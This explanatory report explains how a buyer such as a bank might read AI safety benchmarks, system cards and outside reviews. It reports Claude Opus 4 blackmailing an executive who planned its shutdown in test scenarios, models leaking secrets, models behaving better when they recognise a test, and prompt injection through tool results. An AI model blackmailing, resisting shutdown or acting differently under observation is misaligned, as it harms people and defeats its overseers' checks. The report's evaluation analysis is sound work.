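Matching by type removes flags, as an invented example shows. Suppose an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both score 80% overall, but the first loses its marks on copyright items and the second on requests in scenarios. Because their totals are equal, the method predicts that they will do equally well on every item. The Anthropic model then does better than predicted on copyright items and the OpenAI model does better than predicted on scenarios, so the method may flag items of both types. If the method compares each model only with others that have a similar copyright score, that discrepancy disappears for copyright items.

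The two developers' models may still behave differently. If one company had trained its models hard on copyright, matching models on their copyright scores would hide that difference. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which arises because they calculated the matching scores from the same items they were testing. When they matched models by type of harm, two cybercrime items were still flagged. These results are a reason not to conclude from the total alone that one developer is safer, especially as the averages were close (87% for OpenAI and 89% for Anthropic).

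The sample is small, and models from one developer share training methods, so the 32 models provide less information than 32 unrelated ones would. The results also depend on HELM's automatic judges and on how HELM runs HarmBench. Google, a competitor of both companies, funded the work and employs three of its authors, but the HELM data are public and anyone can repeat the analysis.

### Four tests for agents

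Buyers who want an agent may look for a benchmark with "agent" and "safety" in its description and assume that any of them will do. Wang and colleagues tested whether one such benchmark can stand in for another. They ran four, using the official code, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, once for each model:

- R-Judge shows the model 571 records of agents at work and asks whether each is unsafe.
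- InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows instructions hidden in the results its tools return (300 items).
- AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out 44 harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each it completes.
- AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, in a simulated workplace. Only five models took it, too few for firm conclusions.

The main R-Judge score is F1, which can mislead on balanced tests as well as when harmful traffic is rare. Just under 53% of the R-Judge records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them with a precision of 53%, giving it an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models that gave usable answers scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although they could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

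Two models near this program's level have almost the same F1 but treat harmless records very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly passed 97% of the harmless records and had an F1 of 0.702. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B passed only 4% of them, yet its published results imply an F1 of about 0.70. If the bank used Llama to review its agents' work, it would get an alarm on almost every harmless job. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, clearly separates the two models. It is 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama, and giving the same answer every time would score 0.50.

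The benchmarks also rank models in different orders. The table shows six of the 18 models that completed the three larger benchmarks, with each model's score from 0 to 1 and its rank among the 18. The R-Judge column shows the share of harmless records that the model passed.

| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
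| Nova Lite | 0.94 (2nd) | 0.88 (5th) | 0.76 (5th) |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 (joint 11th) | 0.89 (4th) | 0.31 (16th) |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint last) |

Llama 3.1 8B comes first on AgentHarm and almost last on the other tests. It may have refused the harmful tasks, or it may have tried them and failed, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe. The difference matters to a bank that plans to upgrade within the same model family, because later releases are more skilled and could complete tasks that an earlier model failed. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger and later model, scored only 0.39 on AgentHarm. Lack of skill can't fully explain the scores, though, because Mistral Nemo did worst of the 18 models on a test of hard science questions and still scored only 0.35.

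The benchmarks can disagree without any of them being invalid, because they test different abilities. One tests whether a model spots danger in a record, another whether it ignores a hidden instruction, and another whether it refuses a criminal task. There is no obvious reason why a model good at one should be good at the rest. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of 12 models that also found little agreement among four agent-safety benchmarks. A bank that gave its assistant access to customers' emails should care most about InjecAgent, and choosing the model that scored best on AgentHarm would have been a serious mistake.

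Finding out how benchmarks relate to each other requires testing many models. The team measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. With seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognising harmless work and refusing harmful work. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, so the apparent trade-off was probably due to which models the team happened to test first.

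### Safety and general capability

A model may get a better safety score because it has become more capable in general. For example, a model has to follow what happened in a record to decide whether it is unsafe, and a more capable model will do this better even if nobody has done anything to make it safer. In 2024, Ren, Basart and colleagues called presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing". Wang and colleagues summarise the paper as showing that apparent safety progress can be entangled with general capability.

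The later audit found that the strength of this effect depends on how one calculates the score. Wang and colleagues measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Using the same models' answers to R-Judge, they found that the correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1, +0.71 for balanced accuracy, and only +0.16 for the share of harmless records passed. A developer could therefore choose a measure that makes R-Judge results follow capability closely or hardly at all.

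More capable models don't always look safer. Among 21 models, those with more knowledge were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between capability and good behaviour). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (+0.08). With newer models added, the correlations were −0.16 and +0.34, but the samples are too small to tell whether the relationships really changed. It would be wrong to assume either that safety scores always measure capability or that they never do.

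To find out what a safety score adds beyond capability, the team removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted and compared what was left. The strongest remaining correlation, +0.72 across 19 models, was between AgentHarm and a test of 50 forbidden requests, each in three known jailbreak formats. This is the best evidence in the audit that one of these scores predicts behaviour elsewhere, but both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so some agreement is expected. The 95% interval is also wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, because the 19 models come from only eight developers. Two further models couldn't complete AgentHarm's tool tasks. If both had scored well on it, the interval would have included zero.

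Saturation nearly hid this link. With only one jailbreak format, the correlation was +0.50. Under that format, 11 of 22 models refused every request and tied for the top score, so the ranking could not fully match the one from the other score.

Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on who made them. After adjustment for knowledge, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in rankings on the blackmail scenarios and more than half on the jailbreak test. This suggests developers' choices affect safety, although the groups are small and the adjustment doesn't cover skill at using tools.

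A buyer needn't reject a safety score just because it rises with capability. If a more capable model really is better at recognising scams, the bank's customers benefit whatever the cause. But a buyer who already knows how capable the model is will learn little more from the score, and it isn't good evidence that the developer has worked harder on safety.

### Refusing requests and preventing harm

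Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant that she has lost her savings to a scam and doesn't want to go on living. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss the subject, it will pass a test that counts refusals without giving her a crisis line number or a member of staff to talk to.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of whether a model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. This includes responses to people who mean no harm but could easily be harmed, such as someone asking for the right dose of a drug. A refusal rate can't properly measure safety here, because a wrong dose could injure the person, a refusal might send them to a worse source, and the safest reply may be the correct answer with a warning.

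Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the recommendations on conversations involving suicide and self-harm: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." For biology and cybersecurity, they advise that models help with legitimate requests but omit practical details that would let someone cause harm. They also advise developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, likewise asks applicants to count both harm and over-refusal as failures.

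Counting both errors is an improvement, but it still treats each reply as either an answer or a refusal. A good reply to the grieving customer recognises the danger, responds kindly and directs her to help, and a model may do only some of these. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research that found chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. They would do well on a test of recognition and badly on a test of referral, much like a model that judges other agents' records well but follows instructions hidden in its own inbox.

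The form of a test can hide the same weakness. Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended, and even with the order of the options. A model that picks "suggest a crisis line" from a list of four might never suggest one unprompted. Single-message tests also miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Anthropic warns that people get dangerous information out of models by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth.

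Refusal remains popular as a measure because it is easy to recognise. Almost everyone will agree that "I can't help with that" is a refusal, but they may disagree about whether a reply to a distressed customer was the right one. Anthropic therefore recommends that subject experts help to define a good response and that developers check automatic judges against human experts. That makes tests slower and more expensive, and gives whoever writes the rules more influence over the result. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* points out that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. A company that decides what counts as the right response, and then reports how often its model gives it, can inflate its score more easily than one that counts refusals. Scoring the quality of responses is more useful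 to the bank than counting refusals only if the bank can read the rules and some of the responses.

### Training towards the test

Developers run safety tests during training as well as after it, so they can see which prompts a model fails, change the training and test again. According to *nostalgebraist's shortform*, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 describes how the company ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of the model and used the results to guide training towards passing them. The system card doesn't state a rule for when to stop, but nostalgebraist infers that Anthropic continued until a snapshot passed enough of the tests, then released it. Such a procedure guarantees that the released model mostly passes, so the passes are weak evidence that the tests would have stopped a bad model.

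Choosing among snapshots can produce a perfect score even if training never improves the model. Suppose a developer has 20 snapshots, each of which would fail 2% of all prompts of a certain kind, and tests each on 100 such prompts. Any one snapshot has a 13% chance of passing all 100. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.98^100)^20 ≈ 94%

The developer can then release that snapshot and truthfully report no failures in 100 tests. The usual calculation, three divided by the number of tests, isn't valid because the developer picked the snapshot for its result. On 100 new prompts, the chosen snapshot would fail two on average.

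Training a model on the test prompts it failed can further widen the gap between its score and its actual safety. Suppose a bank's assistant fails a test prompt about moving money out of an elderly relative's account. The developer could train it to check whether the user is authorized before discussing anyone else's money, which would help with thousands of other requests, or to refuse whenever a message mentions an elderly relative. Either change might make the assistant pass the test, and the score would rise by the same amount. Developers can also train on public benchmark prompts by accident, as may have happened with some guardrails.

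A developer that finds a dangerous failure should still train against it, even if doing so contaminates the benchmark. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company turns known failures into fixed tests and tracks the results from one model to the next. The company also uses automated auditors that vary tasks to search for new failures, then builds fixed tests from what they find. The fixed tests are good evidence of whether old problems have come back, while the auditors are better at finding problems that nobody has yet trained against, at least until those findings become fixed tests too.

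The most useful comparison for a buyer is between a model's score on a test the developer knew about and its score on new prompts of the same kind. If the scores are close, the developer's safety improvements probably apply beyond the known test. If the model does much worse on the new prompts, the published score mainly reflects preparation for that test.

### When a mixed score is good enough

A credit score combines missed payments, existing debts and the age of a person's accounts. Lenders can use it without believing that creditworthiness is a single trait, because they have checked such scores against millions of loans and know that people with low scores default more often. A safety score that combined results on copyright and chemical weapons could be just as useful if people had checked it against similar records of incidents. Hardly anyone has checked current composite scores this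 way, so the choice of what to combine, and in what proportions, rests on judgement.

Stewart and colleagues accept that a combined score can still rank models by overall safety, and that this is enough for some purposes. In their data, models available only through a developer's service passed 78% of HarmBench items on average, and openly downloadable ones passed 51%. No individual item showed an unexpected gap between the two groups at the strict threshold, so the difference seems to be spread widely over the test, and the total is a fair summary of it. A bank cutting a list of 20 models to five could reasonably drop those that score far below the rest. It would have much less reason to use the total to choose between two models two points apart.

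Some evidence also suggests that models keep their relative order outside the laboratory. In a study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about what a tester wanted respected warnings more often in production than in similar test cases, so the test understated how often they did so. Even so, models that did better on the test tended to do better in production. OpenAI doesn't report how strong this tendency was, and it studied only its own models and its own test, but comparing test results with production behavior is the right kind of check. The finding supports using such a test to compare models, but not to forecast how often they will fail.

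A buyer can also avoid the problem of mixed scores by making a narrower claim. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends two questions that scientists ask about any experiment: what did the researchers actually measure, and what claims does that support? In her example, a paper finds less of a protein in treated cells and reports that the treatment suppresses the protein's production. The cells could also contain less because they break it down faster, so the measurement supports the claim that they contain less protein more firmly than the claim that they produce less.

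GPT-4.1 nano resisted 94% of the injections in InjecAgent. That figure applies only to hidden instructions in tool results, for one version of the model, in the cases where it produced a valid answer. The last condition matters because the share of valid answers ranged from 39% to 100% across models. If the bank's main worry is instructions hidden in incoming documents, this narrow result is more useful than any overall grade. The model's 13th place on AgentHarm then matters much less, provided that only trusted staff can give the assistant its tasks.

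## How developers test and report on their own models

A buyer who wants a specific result about one model, such as how often it resists instructions hidden in documents, will usually look in the developer's system card. The developer chose the tests, ran most of them and decided how to describe the results. Even a correct figure may come from a different version of the model or different settings, or measure something other than what the buyer wants to know.

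### Reading one system card

Suppose the bank is considering Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model opens with a summary that compares it mainly with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons but worse on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. It rarely refused harmless requests.

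The bank's assistant could help a man find out where his ex-wife has been shopping, so a decline on tracking and surveillance matters to the bank much more than a decline on illegal drugs. A single safety score would have combined the two. But phrases like "slightly lower" give the direction of a change without its size, so the bank also needs the tables.

An older table, for Claude Opus 4.1, shows how much a buyer can learn from a few figures. In 2025, Anthropic measured how often the model responded harmlessly to requests that broke the company's rules. It tested the model with and without extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers.

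| Setting | Harmless responses | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard thinking | 98.45% | ± 0.46 |
| Extended thinking | 99.06% | ± 0.36 |
| Both together | 98.76% | ± 0.29 |

The model gave harmful responses 1.55% of the time with standard thinking and 0.94% with extended thinking. If the bank turned extended thinking off to save money, it might get about 65% more harmful responses to such requests. If the margins of error are 95% confidence intervals, the difference is slightly larger than chance would easily explain. If they are single standard errors, the uncertainty is about twice as large, and chance could easily explain the difference.

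The margins also allow a reader to work out the sample size. With a failure rate p and a standard error s, the number of independent responses is:

p × (1 − p) ÷ s²

This gives about 5,600 responses across both settings if the margins are 95% intervals, or about 1,500 if they are standard errors. Anthropic may have run each prompt several times, so the number of different prompts could be smaller.

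Anthropic ran these tests only in English, so a bank with Bengali-speaking customers can't assume the same rates apply to them. Anthropic had also replaced a few of the prompts and covered more policy areas since its previous card, so a small difference in results from the previous model could come from the new prompts.

The Claude Mythos Preview card has the same problem. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of that card, the model gave harmless responses 97.84% of the time, about 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. For this card, Anthropic added a category on illegal drugs, split another category in two and merged two more. If a model averages 99.2% across 15 equally weighted categories and scores 78% on a newly added sixteenth, its average falls to about 97.9% even though the model hasn't changed. A comparison across cards is fair only if the developer reruns the older model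 on the new test.

A developer could also describe a change as small or large by choosing which older model to compare against. In 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, a little under twice the rate for Claude Opus 4.1 (0.13%) but more than four times the rate for the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.05%). All three rates are so low that most buyers wouldn't notice.

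### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production. In these tests, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, and helped more often with legitimate security work. The bank would use the model with those safeguards on, so it might see more refusals of both malicious requests and legitimate security work.

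Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that developers should test models both with and without safeguards. Testing without safeguards measures what the model could do for someone who bypassed them or stole the weights, and testing with them measures how well the safeguards work.

Suppose two models each give useful help with a fraud in 1% of attempts when their safeguards are on. Without safeguards, model A helps in 2% of attempts and model B in 80%. A buyer needs both sets of figures to see that the models are equally dangerous in ordinary use, but that B would help forty times as often as A if attackers got around the safeguards. A's safeguards are also much weaker than the 1% figure suggests, because they stop only half of the fraud that A is capable of helping with. If the next version of A were as skilled as B and kept its current safeguards, it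 would help in about 40% of attempts.

Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI tested the idea on four models from 2024. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger any filter. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
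|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | under 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 have similar chemistry scores, and o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro have similar refusal results. A reader needs both measures to see that GPT-4o combines a lot of knowledge with weak refusals. But answering exam questions is very different from making a weapon, and the team chose its cut-offs for high risk arbitrarily, so the results are more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measure of danger.

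The team also surveyed what developers had published about seven systems. Only OpenAI's report on o1 gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude without clearly defining the term, Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and DeepSeek had published no safety tests of R1.

Reporting has improved since then. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran a simulated covert influence campaign on a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training and assessed the cybersecurity safeguards on the released model. Google's Gemini documentation assesses content safety and advanced capabilities separately, according to Business Standard. A buyer should still check whether the results with and without safeguards cover the same task. If a developer tests influence campaigns without safeguards and hacking with them, the buyer can't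 work out from the results how much either set of safeguards achieves.

A buyer also needs to know which product the developer tested. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity and is available directly only to vetted customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports the standard safety evaluations for Mythos 5.1, but most banks could buy only Fable. The results for subjects like harassment probably apply to Fable too, because the safeguards differ mainly in the high-risk fields. In those fields, the Mythos results would understate Fable's protections.

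### Choosing what to report

Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a new model that is exactly as safe as the old one. By chance, the new model will score slightly better on about ten of them. If the developer published only those ten results, every figure would be correct, but buyers would see a consistent improvement that doesn't exist.

Outsiders can't easily detect this, but they sometimes notice omissions. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cybersecurity threats, but didn't publish the results. Anthropic said when reporting on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that one biology test had become saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous abilities. When it reported on Claude 4 a few months later, it said the models were below the threshold on this test but didn't repeat the warning.

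The Opus 5.5 card gives less reason for suspicion because Anthropic included several results on which the new model did worse than the old one. Buyers can also compare the tests listed in one report with those in the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has a separate page for each kind of test, including multi-turn jailbreaks, prompt injection, mental health and obeying restrictions. If one disappeared from the next report, a buyer could ask why. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns system cards into trading cards, makes it easier to compare what developers disclose.

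A developer that tests its model on difficult prompts can look worse than one that uses easy prompts, because failure rates on difficult prompts should be much higher than in ordinary use. OpenAI's report, for example, has one page on "challenging prompts" and another on cases that users flagged.

### How hard the testers tried

A developer testing its own model for dangerous abilities has little commercial reason to try hard for a high score, because a low one is good news. Getting a model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation, takes work. The model may need better tools, more time, or instructions that keep it from stopping early or putting its answer in the wrong format. A determined criminal would probably make these improvements.

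Two testers can get very different scores from the same model. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that its predecessor scored 0.21. METR, the nonprofit that built the benchmark, had already got 0.51 from the predecessor, a difference ten times as large as the one Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so elicitation, or how well each tester drew out the model's abilities, may not explain the whole gap.

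A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets. Google DeepMind at first gave a model one attempt at its only test of AI research and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 15% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts about 80% of the time. The right number of attempts depends on the harm. Ten is realistic for someone writing malicious software, who can run it, see whether it works and try again, but less so for someone asking how to mix dangerous chemicals, who may not survive the first mistake.

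### Changes after the test

Developers often complete their tests before the model is final. thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. The test therefore probably overstated the released model's abilities. Further training could just as well make a model more dangerous than the version outsiders tested.

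Safeguards can change even if the model stays the same. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks while it tries to reduce false alarms in its cybersecurity classifiers. Once it narrows the margin, both the false alarm rate and the protection against jailbreaks may differ from those at launch. Developers can also change which requests they allow. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, except that it let anyone use Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code. If a test found that Opus 5 complied with more of these requests than Fable 5, the cause would be the new policy, not necessarily a weaker classifier.

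A developer may also run a model without the safeguards it describes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that the bioweapon filters had been off for these contractor chats for eleven months. The filters could not have stopped anything in those chats, however well they had done in tests.

OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for their October 2026 update. A report on an update is more useful to existing customers than a card written at launch, because a bank, for example, that relied on the original results can check whether they still hold.

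### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If the model then behaves better than it otherwise would, the test understates how often it will misbehave in real use.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising a test in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. Such counts usually rely on what the model writes, so they miss cases where it recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

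Another of Anthropic's 2025 experiments suggests that a model's behaviour can differ a lot depending on whether it treats a situation as real or as a test. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job and information that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. These figures don't prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote and did not manipulate whether it recognised the test. Anthropic examined the cause more directly in Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal activity that they had linked to recognising a test.

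Even a moderate effect could make a test result badly wrong. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test items as tests, and misbehaves in 1% of the cases it recognises and 10% of the others. Its measured failure rate will be 2.8%. If the model mistakes only 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in use will be about 9.6%, more than three times as high.

Tests can also overstate risk. In the OpenAI study, some models respected warnings more often in production than in tests. A model may also wrongly conclude that it's in a test. In the incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The bank therefore can't assume that a model will behave well when it treats a situation as a test.

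### Whether the results support the conclusion

A developer can avoid all of these problems and still draw a conclusion that its results don't support. In 2025, critics often said this about the reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published on dangerous capabilities. Their main complaint was that the companies gave scores, often high ones, and then declared the model safe enough without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

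OpenAI's report on o3 described four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI considered the test close to saturation, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were not there yet. It didn't specify what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it had released with stronger safeguards, but the less capable model could still be dangerous.

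One defense of high thresholds is that most tests are short and self-contained, while building a weapon or running a long cyberattack takes weeks and requires keeping track of a lot of information. A model could beat experts on a quiz and still be little use in a laboratory. This is plausible, but if the tests are too limited to show that a model is dangerous, they can't establish its safety either. It also doesn't explain why Anthropic treated one of two similar models as possibly dangerous and the other as not.

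Better tests might not matter much if companies release their models regardless of the results. The reports would then be less useful to the public, but buyers could still use them to choose between models.

Some reports now lay out their arguments much more clearly than in 2025, when readers often had to guess what the argument was. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report divides its case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations. One claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A reader who disagrees with the case can identify which claim they think is wrong.

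When Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, one of its thresholds was whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research progress. thezvi reports that Anthropic estimated the pace at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 alternative fits to the data gave at least 2. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. The day after the release, in a filing for its stock market listing, it stated that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. thezvi thinks the current model had already met it, and still can't tell what results would have changed the company's mind on biology or cybersecurity. The disagreement about research is at least over a published number and a stated threshold, which is an improvement. On the published figures, Anthropic could reasonably say that a doubling was less likely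 than not, but it couldn't rule one out.

A frank safety report also doesn't guarantee that the company is careful. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for its major launches, then resigned in autumn 2026. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the problem goes deeper than particular rules.

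### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other's tests, so the results are a better measure of the models than of the products customers used.

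The best-known result concerns hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but gave more false answers. It's hard to name a winner. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions, another declines ten, and each gets half of its answers right. The first gives 15 correct answers and 15 false ones, and the second gives 45 of each. A bank would probably prefer the first for questions about customers' pensions, where a false answer could be expensive, and might accept the second for staff who check every answer.

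The Claude models followed the operator's instructions well when a user's message conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with misuse, but judged that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. The finding about o3 is more credible because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

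The exercise removed one conflict of interest, since neither company was grading its own product. But the companies were direct competitors, and each knew better how to get good results from its own models than from the other's. Neither set of tests was designed to compare developers fairly. The models are now more than a year old, so the exercise is more useful as an example of how developers could check each other than as a guide to what to buy.

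### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in 2026. It thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR was more critical in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, writing that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) later published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public report.

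In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the eight-claim argument from August. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its feedback. thezvi summarised the review as questioning Anthropic's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

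These two judgements are compatible, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. The weakness matters more over time, though, because Anthropic's later system cards describe only what has changed since the previous assessment. thezvi likes this format but worries that the company could dismiss one small change after another until the original argument no longer holds.

METR had much more access for its next review. It saw the private version of the August report, interviewed staff and studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic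 is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also said that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. An outsider with only the public report would have had little chance of discovering this.

Readers can't fully check METR's work either. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR, a nonprofit, doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts free access to their models.

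Anthropic has given METR more freedom under a separate arrangement announced on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. Their work will probably be the best outside check on any developer's claims about catastrophic risk, but it won't measure how often the bank's assistant will give one customer's account details to another.

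## Turning test results into an estimate of risk in one deployment

No developer or outside reviewer can tell the bank how often its assistant will give one customer's account details to another, because that depends partly on how often people try to get them. The bank can estimate it by combining test results with facts about its own customers. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying three quantities for each kind of harm:

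risk = failure rate × frequency × severity

The first two together give the likelihood of harm. Benchmarks supply only the failure rate, so the buyer has to find the other two.

### Where the three numbers come from

The failure rate is the share of test requests in one category that get a harmful response. Yu and colleagues treat it as a conditional probability, the chance that the model fails given that someone makes a request of that kind. This works only if real requests resemble the test requests.

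The best source for a failure rate is the buyer's own test of the system it will use, and the next best is a table of results by category in a system card. The rate has to be measured on the exact model being deployed. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* that Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of 1,100 high-risk medical requests, while UltraMedical, a version with further medical training, did so for 61.2%. A bank that trains a model on its own documents therefore needs a failure rate measured after that training.

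The risk estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other answers where the model should have refused, and the broadest also adds gibberish. If the bank multiplied the failure rate under the broadest definition by the cost of a data leak, it would be treating gibberish as a leak.

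Frequency is the share of all requests that fall into the category. A bank that already runs a chat service can estimate it by having staff label a random sample of conversations. Counting the guardrail's blocks is a poor substitute, since most blocks may be false alarms when harmful requests are rare. Before launch, the bank could use call-centre records or a small pilot. Public chat logs are a last resort, because people probably talk to their bank about different things. Yu and colleagues use one such log, WildChat, where 5.93% of requests involve sexual content and 0.05% involve self-harm.

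Severity is the harm one failure does, in money or points. The bank can look up past compensation payments, fraud losses and fines. For harms without a price, it will need experts to rate the severity, and it should record their reasons. Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the severity levels in only 14 of the 36 benchmarks that have them.

### How the ranking can change

Suppose the bank tests two models on requests for help writing abusive messages and on attempts to get another customer's details. In every million requests, it expects 9,000 of the first kind and 100 of the second.

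| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, abusive messages | 2% | 6% |
| Failure rate, other customers' details | 10% | 4% |
| Average failure rate | 6% | 5% |
| Failures per million requests | 180 + 10 = 190 | 540 + 4 = 544 |
| Weighted total, if a leak is 100 times as harmful | 180 + 1,000 = 1,180 | 540 + 400 = 940 |

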